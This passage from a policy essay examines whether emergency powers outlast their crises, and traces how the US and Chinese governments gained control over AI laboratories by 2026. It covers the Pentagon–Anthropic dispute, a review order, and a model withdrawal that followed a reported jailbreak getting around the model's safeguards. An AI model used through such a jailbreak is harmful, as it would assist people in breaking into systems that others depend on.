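The railroad companies kept legal ownership and received payments based on their earlier profits. A law of March 1918 required the government to return the lines within 21 months of a peace treaty. William McAdoo, who ran the railroads for the government, asked Congress for five more years, and the railroad unions wanted permanent public ownership. Congress agreed to neither, but the law that returned the railroads also gave a federal commission power to set minimum rates, approve mergers and decide whether a company could build or abandon a line. Congress did not seriously loosen this regulation until the 1970s.

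Price controls ended partly because people stopped cooperating. In 1946 ranchers kept cattle off the market and shops ran out of meat. President Truman lifted the controls on meat three weeks before a congressional election. His party lost, and he lifted most of the other controls a few days later. Production controls had ended sooner because factories had customers waiting for cars and refrigerators. The wartime income tax lasted longer. About 4 million Americans paid income tax in 1939 and about 43 million in 1945, and employers have withheld it from wages since 1943.

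The Atomic Energy Act carried a wartime monopoly into peacetime, which makes it the closest precedent for a government takeover of AI. It was not strictly an emergency power, because Congress passed it as a permanent law a year after the war. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, explain that nuclear weapons research was "born secret". Under this law, new weapons research was secret from the start, even if a university scientist did it without government help, whereas secrecy normally begins when an official classifies a document.

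The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let researchers share more nuclear science with industry and allowed companies to run reactors under license, though the government owned the fuel until 1964. Rivalry helped bring this about, because the Soviet Union and Britain already had the bomb and the US government feared they would also lead in nuclear power. Rivalry can therefore lead a government to give up part of a monopoly if it is slowing the country down. However, the act also explicitly added weapons design to the information kept secret.

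Congress could separate nuclear power stations from nuclear bombs fairly easily. A government would find it harder to release civilian AI while keeping control of military AI, because the same model may write software for a hospital and find weaknesses in a rival's computers.

The Defense Production Act had expiry dates, but Congress has renewed it more than 50 times. Mark and Scher note that its stated aim includes meeting defense needs in "peacetime", and later Congresses widened its definition of national defense to include disaster response. Presidents have since used it for purposes far removed from the Korean War, including AI. The act probably survived partly because its remaining powers bother few people. A company that has to fill a defense order first still gets paid, whereas price controls annoyed ranchers and shoppers every day.

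In the first two cases, people with a strong interest in ending the controls could push for it, though four cases can't establish a general rule. The railroads still had owners who wanted them back. If a government merged the leading AI companies into one project, there might be no separate companies left to demand independence. Price controls also failed because ranchers could withhold something the government needed. Automation could weaken that kind of pressure.

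### The National Emergencies Act

Many American emergency powers become available only when the president declares an emergency. President Wilson declared the first such emergency in February 1917, and Congress ended it in 1921, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021). Later emergencies lasted longer. The journalist Becky Little recounts that a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated ones still in force, including Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933 and Truman's emergency from the Korean War. The committee also listed about 470 legal provisions that gave the executive extraordinary authority in an emergency.

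Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The president now has to declare an emergency publicly and specify which powers he will use. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that a declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Other laws grant the powers themselves.

Congress was supposed to be the main check. Under the original act, both houses could end an emergency by majority vote, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that such "legislative vetoes" were unconstitutional. Congress now has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) calls the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto effectively insurmountable. If every senator votes, a president needs the support of only 34 of the 100 to keep an emergency going. Congress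 voted twice in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed both resolutions, and both override attempts failed.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 emergencies up to June 2026. At least 47 were still in force, up from 30 in February 2019 (Aftergood, *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*, 2019). The oldest still in force dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Congress has ended only one of the 91, the COVID-19 emergency, through a resolution President Biden signed in 2023. Trump declared another on August 26, 2026, to protect the electricity grid (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency*, 2026), bringing the number in force to about 48. He had also declared an emergency over the grid in 2020, and no president formally ended or renewed it.

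These numbers overstate the effect on life in the United States, since most of the emergencies support sanctions on foreigners. But two of them concern the technology race. President Biden declared one of the two in August 2023 to restrict American investment in AI and other sensitive technologies in China, and President Trump renewed it in August 2025.

US export controls show how weak an expiry date can be. Congress made its main export control law temporary, but several times from 1983 onward, presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force after the law lapsed. The latest of these emergencies dates from 2001, and Trump renewed it in 2025, even though Congress had passed a permanent export control law in 2018.

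Presidents have also begun to use emergency powers more often at home. By Diamond's count, Trump issued about as many orders mentioning an emergency in the first year of his second term as any recent predecessor had in a whole presidency. The count leaves out orders based on the main economic sanctions law. One of his declarations, an energy emergency, let him waive limits on using the Defense Production Act to direct investment in industry. A temporary power could remove limits on a standing one in this way because the only legal condition for the waiver was that he had declared an emergency.

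### Emergencies and democratic decline

A long emergency does not necessarily damage democracy. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), the best-known statistical test of whether emergencies usually do, covers 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. It found that democracies were 59 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. For example, if 5 in 100 democracies eroded in an ordinary year, about 8 in 100 would erode in a year with an emergency.

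A riot or economic collapse might cause both the emergency and the damage to democracy, so part of the 59 percent may not be due to emergency powers. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), a later version of the study, argues that these powers could still contribute because they let a leader weaken institutions while appearing to follow the constitution.

In one case in India, authority moved from a regional government to the national one. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, Narendra Modi's government used emergency measures and then a constitutional change to remove the special status and autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir in 2018 and 2019. The constitutional change was meant to last after the temporary emergency measures ended.

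The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt treat declaring an emergency as a choice in which leaders weigh the extra powers they would gain against the political difficulty of declaring one, such as having to win a vote in parliament. About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, which differ greatly in how much power they give and how hard they make it to declare an emergency. In a 2022 article, they compared countries hit by natural disasters and found that disasters of the same severity killed more people where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers. They had not expected this, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. Human rights also suffered more where declaring an emergency was easier.

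Countries with weak institutions may both write emergency rules that grant broad powers and handle disasters badly, which would explain part of the pattern. The finding is still evidence against the assumption that broader powers at least make people safer.

Emergency powers may also matter less than other effects of a threat. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, considers three ways terrorism could harm democracy, including emergency powers. It tentatively concludes that terrorism does most of its damage by speeding the growth of the state and corrupting democratic politics. If AI rivalry works similarly, a country could become less democratic without declaring an emergency.

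### Posner and Vermeule's objections

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who want courts and legislatures to defer to the executive in emergencies, doubt that there is a ratchet. They complain that people who believe in one seldom explain why power should move in only one direction. The public may accept a measure out of fear, but opponents can repeal it once the fear passes. Judges who deferred during a war can later treat the case as an exception.

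People who think governments give back emergency powers cite American history. The government suspended civil liberties during the Civil War and both world wars, yet Americans had more legal rights in 2000 than in 1860. If each war had permanently reduced those rights, few would have remained.

Posner and Vermeule add that keeping a power is not always a mistake, because a government can learn something useful from a crisis. Few people would want to abolish a good system for detecting epidemics just because it was created during one. They also argue that if everyone knew that emergency powers became permanent, legislators could refuse to grant some of them in the first place.

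The historical argument is convincing about some rights but less so about administrative power. After the First World War, Congress repealed the Sedition Act of 1918, which had made much criticism of the government a crime. But it kept the Espionage Act of 1917, which prosecutors used in 2023 against an airman who had leaked secret documents. Rights could also have expanded for other reasons while the executive kept many of its wartime powers. Higgs wrote mainly about authority over the economy, so his account and Posner and Vermeule's could both be largely right.

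Their point about repeal is weaker under current law. Even if public fear had passed and most members of Congress voted to end an emergency, the president could veto the resolution. Legislators also cannot refuse a power when an emergency begins if an earlier Congress has granted it.

### A rivalry without an armistice

Wars between states usually have a clear end date. The railroad law could set its deadline at 21 months after a peace treaty, and in 1946 nobody could justify price controls as necessary to defeat Japan. A campaign against terrorism has no such date, and in September 2026 Trump renewed the emergency that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, for the 25th year in a row (Zhang 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

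An AI rivalry would probably be even harder to declare over. A lead in AI might last only months, and the country behind would keep trying to catch up. Officials could argue that they needed emergency powers because the lead was narrow, then keep them after it widened by arguing that they were working. A treaty with China might reduce the danger, but enforcing it would require inspections and security rules, so some new powers would remain.

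A decisive advantage would end the contest, but it could also leave whoever controls the AI strong enough to ignore a law requiring them to give back their emergency powers.

Legislatures can set an end date themselves. Somin (2026) argues in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* that American emergency powers badly need reform. A common proposal would end each emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to continue it. The president would then need a majority in both houses to keep the powers, whereas now a third of one house is enough to sustain a veto of a resolution ending them. The law professor Bruce Ackerman has proposed a stricter version, in which the majority required for each extension rises from 60 to 70 and then 80 percent. Under his version, a small minority could eventually end any emergency by voting against an extension, even if the emergency powers were still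 necessary.

Regular votes on whether to renew emergency powers can become routine, as the renewals of the Defense Production Act suggest. The threat of expiry is more credible if Congress requires evidence before each vote, such as an independent assessment of whether a rival could still steal or match the leading American models. Much of this evidence would come from the agencies that want to keep the powers, so Congress would need its own experts with access to classified information. It would also have to prevent presidents from replacing an expired law with an emergency declaration, as they have done with export controls.

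Some things the government takes in an emergency, such as model weights, would be hard to return even if everyone agreed to end it. A government that gives a railroad back to its owners no longer has it, but officials who had copied a company's model weights could return the data center and keep the model. Congress would have to require them to destroy the copies and find some way to check that they had.

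## What the United States and China have done with AI so far

By December 2026 both the American and Chinese governments could influence which models AI laboratories released and who could use them, though neither had seized a laboratory. China had most of this influence before the AI rivalry intensified. The United States gained most of its influence within a few months in 2026, almost entirely through the executive branch and without new laws from Congress.

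Only part of the American record fits the view that rivalry was the main cause. If it was, we would expect officials to have cited rivalry when they took new powers, and to have taken those powers after Chinese advances.

### American measures since 2023

The table leaves out the campaign to override state AI laws.

| Measure | Stated reason | Legal instrument | Who gained authority | Who could review it | Reversed? |
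|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules, October 2023 | Safety and security risks of powerful models | Defense Production Act | Commerce Department, over developers and owners of large computing clusters | Courts and Congress | Yes, in January 2025 |
| Stake in Intel, August 2025 | Making advanced chips at home | Agreement that turned federal grants into shares | The executive, as a shareholder | Mainly Congress | No |
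| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Winning a race for technological dominance | Executive order | Energy Department, mainly over its own laboratories | Congress, through the budget | No |
| Ban on Anthropic, February and March 2026 | Danger that the company might sabotage military systems | Presidential directive and two procurement laws | President and defense secretary, over contractors | Courts | In part |
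| Executive Order 14409, June 2, 2026 | Defense against cyberattack, and AI dominance | Executive order that cites no statute as its basis | National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies, over developers who take part | Congress; the order gives nobody a right to sue | No |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models, June 12, 2026 | A way around the models' safeguards, according to officials | Export control letter | Commerce Department | Courts, within narrow limits | Yes, on July 1 |
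| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 26, 2026 | OpenAI cited only the government's request | None | The executive, informally | Nobody, formally | Yes, around July 8 |
| Review framework, August 2026 | Same as the June order | Unpublished document | The agencies named in the June order | Hard for anyone to review while it is secret | No |

The 2023 rules gave the government information but no power to stop a release. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including safety test results. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. The ratchet effect would not predict such a complete retreat, but sixteen months later Trump signed an order seeking earlier and closer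 access to new models than Biden's rules had.

In the Intel deal, the government converted about $8.9 billion in grants into roughly a tenth of the chipmaker's shares. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. In June 2026 Trump also showed interest in government stakes in the leading AI laboratories, which are still privately owned. Such stakes would give the government a share of the profits and perhaps a reason to protect the companies. So far, though, the power to refuse permission has mattered more than ownership. The government took two of Anthropic's models off the market in one evening without owning any of the company.

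Of the measures in the table, the Genesis Mission relies most openly on the race with rivals and takes the least from anyone. Trump's order compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project and directed the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI-assisted research. Companies can join as partners but keep their models and staff, so the mission is far from the merged project that Aschenbrenner expected.

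### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human control. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded that the company allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

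Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it, even business unrelated to defense. The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two procurement laws. Congress passed the older law in 2010 because it feared adversaries would sabotage military computer systems. That law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from certain sensitive systems, but not from the rest of a contractor's business.

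The company sued in two courts, which disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it. She noted that the company could not alter or switch off a model once the military had installed it. In Washington, an appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one on September 25, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its work. The majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s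 Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

Rivalry with China explains little of this. Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned China when they announced the ban. They complained that a "radical left" company wanted to dictate to the armed forces. The Pentagon's general wish for models without restrictions probably comes partly from its rivalry with China, the country it spends the most effort preparing to fight. But a government that mainly wanted to beat China would have tried to keep one of the best available models. The threat to use the Defense Production Act would have served that aim, while the ban gave the model up.

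The government also didn't behave as if it feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth formally designated the company, the official who had written the case against it emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April several agencies began preparing to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model. The Pentagon did have a reasonable complaint, since an army may not want a supplier to decide how it uses a product, and Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. That complaint would justify ending the contract, but not telling other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic.

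### How review became compulsory in practice

Mythos was so good at finding weaknesses in software that Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organizations. It could help banks, hospitals and governments repair their systems, but also help criminals or foreign spies break into them. The president responded with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

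Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order calls this voluntary and says that it does not authorize a licensing system.

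Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't limit how long a model can be restricted to trusted partners. The 30-day wait comes before release to these partners, although press reports described it as a wait before public release. The public might wait much longer, or never get the model at all.

Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* why developers would find it hard to stay out. The test is classified, so a company has to approach the government to learn whether the test applies to a model. Companies also want a say in who gets early access, which they can have only by taking part. And they had just seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused a request.

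Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry so that their own staff could use the most advanced models. The executive branch was becoming both a reviewer of frontier models and one of their most important customers.

On June 12, before the review process existed, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic and told it to deny all foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a public version of the same model. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell who was foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials had already asked the company to pause the release, without success. They acted after Amazon apparently reported a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards.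 Mythos came back first for a small group of approved cyber defenders, and both models were back by July 1.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* shows that the letter's legal basis was doubtful. The rule the department cited concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can legally count as an export, but Fable's users see only its answers, not its weights or code. The department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and said that the mere possibility of access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

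The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of Fable's ability from its answers alone. That reply is harder to accept because the rules don't treat a finished program as a release of technology to a foreigner, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code. One of Fable's users sued on June 23, but Anthropic got its models back before any court decided the question. Congress has exempted export control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies, which leaves mainly constitutional claims and claims that officials plainly exceeded their legal authority.

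On June 26, two weeks after the letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government wanted this limited release but had not ordered it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to give everyone access. The government approved a general release about twelve days later. In early August officials reportedly finished the permanent framework for such reviews but did not publish it.

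In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system. He worries that a president could secretly give one party's campaign early access to a new model, or approve a friendly company's models while holding back a competitor's. He gives no evidence that either has happened. In a later article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), he found that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

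The center is a critic of the administration, but people on the right made similar complaints. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written on the day of the GPT-5.6 release, says that even the administration did not seem to know what a company had to do to win approval. Without a written standard, an official can be too strict with one company and too lenient with another, and neither the companies nor the courts can easily show it. A published standard would reduce this problem even if it made the review compulsory.

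### Soft nationalization by stages

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a Cairo Review article comparing the two countries, describes soft nationalization as a series of stages. Governments first demand to see what laboratories are doing, then require permission for some releases. In the third stage, laboratories do classified work in secure facilities, depend on military customers and get priority for chips and electricity. Outright seizure becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs.

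The United States reached the first stage in 2023, partly left it in 2025 when compulsory reporting ended, and reached the second in June 2026. Parts of the third have also begun. Claude already ran on classified systems, and Anthropic's engineers reportedly work inside the NSA. The stages therefore don't have to come in order, and a government can go back.

The United States is further from the final stage. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn referred to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, but the article reasonably treats this as contingency planning. Taking over a laboratory would raise difficult questions about pay, liability and the Constitution. It would also give the executive little power it doesn't already have, as long as companies comply with its requests.

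The June letter showed that cloud companies can also play a part in these decisions. Amazon rents computing power to Anthropic and has invested in it, and Amazon's warning reached senior officials, who then acted against the model. A government that relies on such warnings needs fewer inspectors of its own. But a cloud company may also develop models that compete with the ones it reports on, so officials would need a way to check its claims.

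### Rivalry and the other possible causes

The events just before these measures offer the most useful clue to their cause. The clearest Chinese advance of the period came in January 2025, when the company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Over the following months his administration removed rules, promoted exports and sped up permits for data centers. He had promised much of this before the election, so DeepSeek did not cause it. The release also did not lead him to take control of American laboratories.

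The 2026 controls followed events at home: a contract dispute, the announcement of Mythos and the report of a jailbreak. *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Trump said he was considering further controls after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. Fear of cyberattack therefore explains the timing of the June order much better than Chinese progress does.

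Fear of cyberattack and fear of China overlap, however. Chinese state hackers are among the attackers that American officials worry about most, and the NSA has reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Even if China were friendly, the government would probably still want some control over a model that could help criminals shut down hospitals. But it might have given the job to someone else, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian office in the Commerce Department that had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. Trump instead put an intelligence agency in charge of deciding which models count, and classified the test. Rivalry probably had more effect on who got the new authority and how secretly they could use it than on whether the government acted at all.

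Political conflict with one company best explains the ban on Anthropic, but it explains the June letter less well. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that people wondered whether the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic was behind the letter and that allies of the administration denied it. The treatment of OpenAI supports the denial, because the government had no such feud with OpenAI and still limited its next model two weeks later. The government only made a request of OpenAI, but it had also made a request of Anthropic and issued an order after Anthropic refused. Dislike of Anthropic may have made officials quicker to issue an order, but they evidently worried about powerful hacking models from any company.

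A third explanation, from Just Security, is that the June order continued Trump's usual way of governing. In this account, the administration prefers broad discretion to formal rules, avoids the courts where it can, and makes deals with powerful private groups. It then rewards allies and punishes enemies by controlling access to something they need. The article compares the order to a "compact" that offered universities better access to federal money if they accepted new obligations, which the administration did not need a foreign rival to justify. The growth of presidential power therefore explains much of the form of the AI measures, such as the reliance on informal requests, but not their timing.

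Just Security also expects the largest AI companies to benefit, because the government would mark them as trusted and smaller competitors would struggle to catch up. This partly supports the view that race politics strengthens companies. But the dispute with Anthropic fits better with the state capturing companies than with companies capturing the state, since Anthropic lost its contracts after refusing a request, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. The state's power also had limits, since agencies wanted Anthropic's Mythos even while the government was calling the company a danger to national security.

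Old rivalries also contributed indirectly, through the laws they left behind. The Pentagon punished Anthropic under statutes meant for saboteurs, the Commerce Department stopped Americans from using Fable under a rule about foreign military intelligence, and Hegseth could threaten to use the Defense Production Act. Like Tilly's tax offices, these laws outlasted the conflicts that produced them. They let officials control American companies without asking Congress, even when those officials were not thinking mainly about a foreign rival.

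### Rivalry as a reason to hold back

Rivalry restrained the executive branch at least once. Trump planned to sign an earlier version of the June order on May 21 but called off the ceremony at the last minute. Several technology executives had reportedly objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump himself said he called it off because he did not want to "get in the way of" the country's lead in AI, as *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) reports.

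The earlier version would have given the government access for up to 90 days. Some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The version Trump signed twelve days later allowed 30. David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI adviser until March, had helped persuade him to delay, and dropped his opposition once the period was shorter. The change helped companies that release a new model every few months, because they could lose much of their advantage in 90 days.

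It is hard to know how much of this restraint was due to China. Companies that dislike a rule have reason to cite the race, whatever their real objection, and Sacks had also opposed regulation on other grounds. Even so, they needed an argument that Trump would accept. The restraint was also narrow. The new order kept the classified test and the system of trusted partners, and ten days after signing it, the government forced two models off the market without using the order.

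Still, Fable and Mythos returned within three weeks, and GPT-5.6 reached the public in less than two. The official quoted by Transformer had expected Fable to stay restricted only for the few weeks the government needed to strengthen its own defenses, so rivalry may have had little to do with how soon Fable returned. But each additional week of restrictions would have given foreign competitors time to catch up and win customers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), published while the restrictions were in force, warned that they could slow American companies and help Chinese ones develop and sell rival models.

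Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which gives them an unusual advantage with foreign customers. A foreign hospital or ministry that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it whatever Beijing later decides, but it can lose access to an American model overnight if Washington orders the model withdrawn. An American president who often withdrew models would therefore push foreign customers toward China. That risk gives the president a reason for restraint that rulers in earlier wartime rivalries mostly lacked. It helps protect the release of models to paying customers, but it doesn't protect a company that refuses to do what the Pentagon wants.

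### How China steers its laboratories

Chinese officials already have the powers to do most of what American officials attempted in 2026. The Cairo Review calls their method "steering". Its account relies largely on official policy documents, which are better evidence of Beijing's intentions than of its success.

Chinese developers must register their models as well as pass the 2023 security assessment for public chatbots. Officials can also use cybersecurity reviews and data rules to delay a product or make it more expensive. State-owned companies are important customers and partners, and the agency that supervises them has told them to invest in computing power and support the use of AI across industry. The current five-year plan includes government purchases and leasing of computing services, and national systems to monitor those services. A laboratory that needs more chips or a large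 customer therefore has a strong reason to follow official priorities.

Chinese Communist Party officials can also give a company informal guidance, place party members inside it, or make clear to its founder what the leadership expects. None of this requires a court order or a published rule, so it is difficult for outsiders to tell whether a company is obeying the party or simply agrees with it.

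Much of China's control over companies and online content predates the AI rivalry. Chinese company law has provided for party organizations inside companies since 1993, and websites have needed a license or registration since 2000. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got a seat on its board, mainly to control online content. That stake gave Beijing a more direct say in ByteDance than the American government got in Intel by taking a tenth of the company. China's 2023 chatbot rules extended the same information controls to a new product. They would probably exist even if the United States had no AI industry, because the Communist Party wants to control what people read regardless of who produces it.

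Rivalry has had a clearer effect on chips and researchers. After the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, the Chinese government pressed companies to depend less on American suppliers. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, and Reuters reported two months later that new data centers with state funding had to use Chinese chips. That year, Chinese officials also told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States, according to the Wall Street Journal. Each measure took a decision away from private companies or individuals because of a foreign rival, as the bellicist thesis would predict.

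The Chinese government has nevertheless avoided seizing the country's AI laboratories, for reasons similar to those Cowen and Thierer give for private development in the United States. The best Chinese laboratories depend on young engineers who could work elsewhere, on open exchange with other researchers, and on competition among companies in several cities. If officials took over a laboratory, some researchers might leave and the rest might spend their time satisfying superiors. More chips from the state might not make up for the loss. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund that no ministry had chosen to lead China's AI industry.

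Even mild government steering can delay an AI company's work. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The training kept failing, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for that part of the work, and the model came out late. Beijing may accept such delays in order to become independent of American suppliers, but they still point to the problems that might arise if officials made all of a laboratory's technical decisions.

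China therefore complicates the view that countries with dispersed power win. Its government spreads the work of building AI among competing companies, and this seems to help China compete. But no company in China could publicly refuse the military, sue the government and win, as Anthropic did in California. Competition among developers can make a country better at AI without giving anyone in it the means to resist the state.

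According to the Cairo Review, Beijing would likely consider harsher measures if, for example, war broke out over Taiwan, a serious accident occurred, a laboratory became indispensable and resisted guidance, or evidence emerged that American laboratories had crossed a dangerous threshold. Even then, officials would probably start with stricter licensing, compulsory access to models and control over the supply of chips. Formal ownership would be a last resort, because Beijing can make a private company serve the state without it.

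### How each government reads the other's controls

Each country's measures give the other a reason to adopt more. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts interpret the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a private company's values limit what it does for national security. They also point to the engineers inside the NSA, the former NSA director on OpenAI's board, and Biden's use of a wartime production law. They were likely to see the withdrawal of Fable as further evidence that laboratories and intelligence agencies work together, more than as a safety measure.

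American analysts often make the same inference about China, treating every strong Chinese laboratory as effectively part of the armed forces because Beijing can compel companies to cooperate. The article finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in military work, and notes that American ones openly are. American officials disagree, and one told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services. Outsiders can't easily settle this because such work would be secret in either country.

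In both readings, a government's power to compel a company counts as evidence of a military plan. To other countries, a government that reviews models because it fears hackers looks much like one collecting weapons. The American review is especially easy to misread because an intelligence agency runs it and its rules are secret. Officials could make it less alarming without giving up much by publishing the rules and keeping only the test questions classified.

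Leaders of American AI companies add to the suspicion. When they compare advanced AI to nuclear weapons, Chinese officials who already think the companies and the government are closely connected may take this as a statement of American intentions. Amodei's call for democracies to gain a military lead through AI is even easier to read that way. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, rejects the nuclear comparison because people also use his company's chips for games and medical imaging. He has an interest in selling chips to China, but he may be right that the comparison encourages governments to treat a commercial technology as a weapon.

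The two systems have become more alike in some respects. Both governments now examine powerful models before their public release, and both have bought shares in technology companies. American critics of this trend fear that it will outlast its purpose. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a regulatory checkpoint built with good intentions will inevitably become a political tool.

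Governments that face the same technology may arrive at similar controls independently, though. American officials did not say they were copying China's security assessments, and they had their own reason to inspect a model that could break into banks. In the clearest case of copying, China followed the United States. In October 2025 Beijing announced export controls on rare earths, metals needed for chipmaking equipment and many weapons, and applied them even to some goods made abroad with Chinese materials. Washington had used the same kind of rule for years to keep foreign-made chips from Chinese companies. Beijing suspended the broadest of its rules a month later as part of a trade truce.

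An agreement could slow this process without ending the competition. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has suggested an international body for AI that might include China, modeled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities. The two governments considered a dialogue about frontier models when their presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, largely because of Mythos. The Cairo Review expected such talks to produce narrow understandings at most, for example on reporting accidents or keeping dangerous models from terrorists. Even with these, officials would know more about what the rival is doing and have less room to exaggerate it when asking for new powers at home.

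## Which checks on power hold when rivalry is invoked

The US executive branch gained most of the new authority over AI in 2026. How much this threatens democracy depends on whether anyone can still stop a president who cites China or national security. Judges, legislators, state officials, competing companies, journalists and the government's own staff can each do so to some extent, but some act too slowly and others can't see what they are supposed to check.

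### The steel seizure

The leading American case on presidential power in an emergency comes from the Korean War. In April 1952 steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued. On June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither the Constitution nor any law authorized the seizure. Five years earlier, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it. Truman gave the mills back the same day, and the workers went on strike.

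Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence than the main one. He sorted presidential actions into three categories:

- Congress has authorized the action. The president's power is then greatest, because it combines his own powers with everything Congress can delegate.
- Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the president and Congress may both have authority.
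- Congress has forbidden it, openly or by implication. The president's power is then weakest, because he can rely only on constitutional powers of his own that Congress can't override.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category. He wrote that in the twilight zone, inaction by Congress may "enable, if not invite" a president to act alone (reprinted by Teaching American History).

Suppose a president sent soldiers into an American AI laboratory and put a general in charge because he believed that China was about to build superintelligence. If Congress had already passed a law allowing this, the company could probably do little except demand the compensation that the Constitution requires. Without such a law, the president might cite the Defense Production Act. The act lets him put defense orders first, but Business Today (2026) notes that it does not typically allow the government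 to seize companies. The original act included a power to requisition property, which Congress let lapse in 1953. A court could treat the lapse as Congress's refusal to allow such seizures, and so put this one in the category where Justice Jackson considered presidential power weakest.

The president could also cite a 1948 military draft law that still lets him take over a plant if its owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. His lawyers could argue that a data center is a plant, and the company could reply that Congress meant goods such as shells and trucks. According to Lawfare, the Defense Production Act's powers of compulsion, which were designed for steel mills and tank factories, also fit AI awkwardly.

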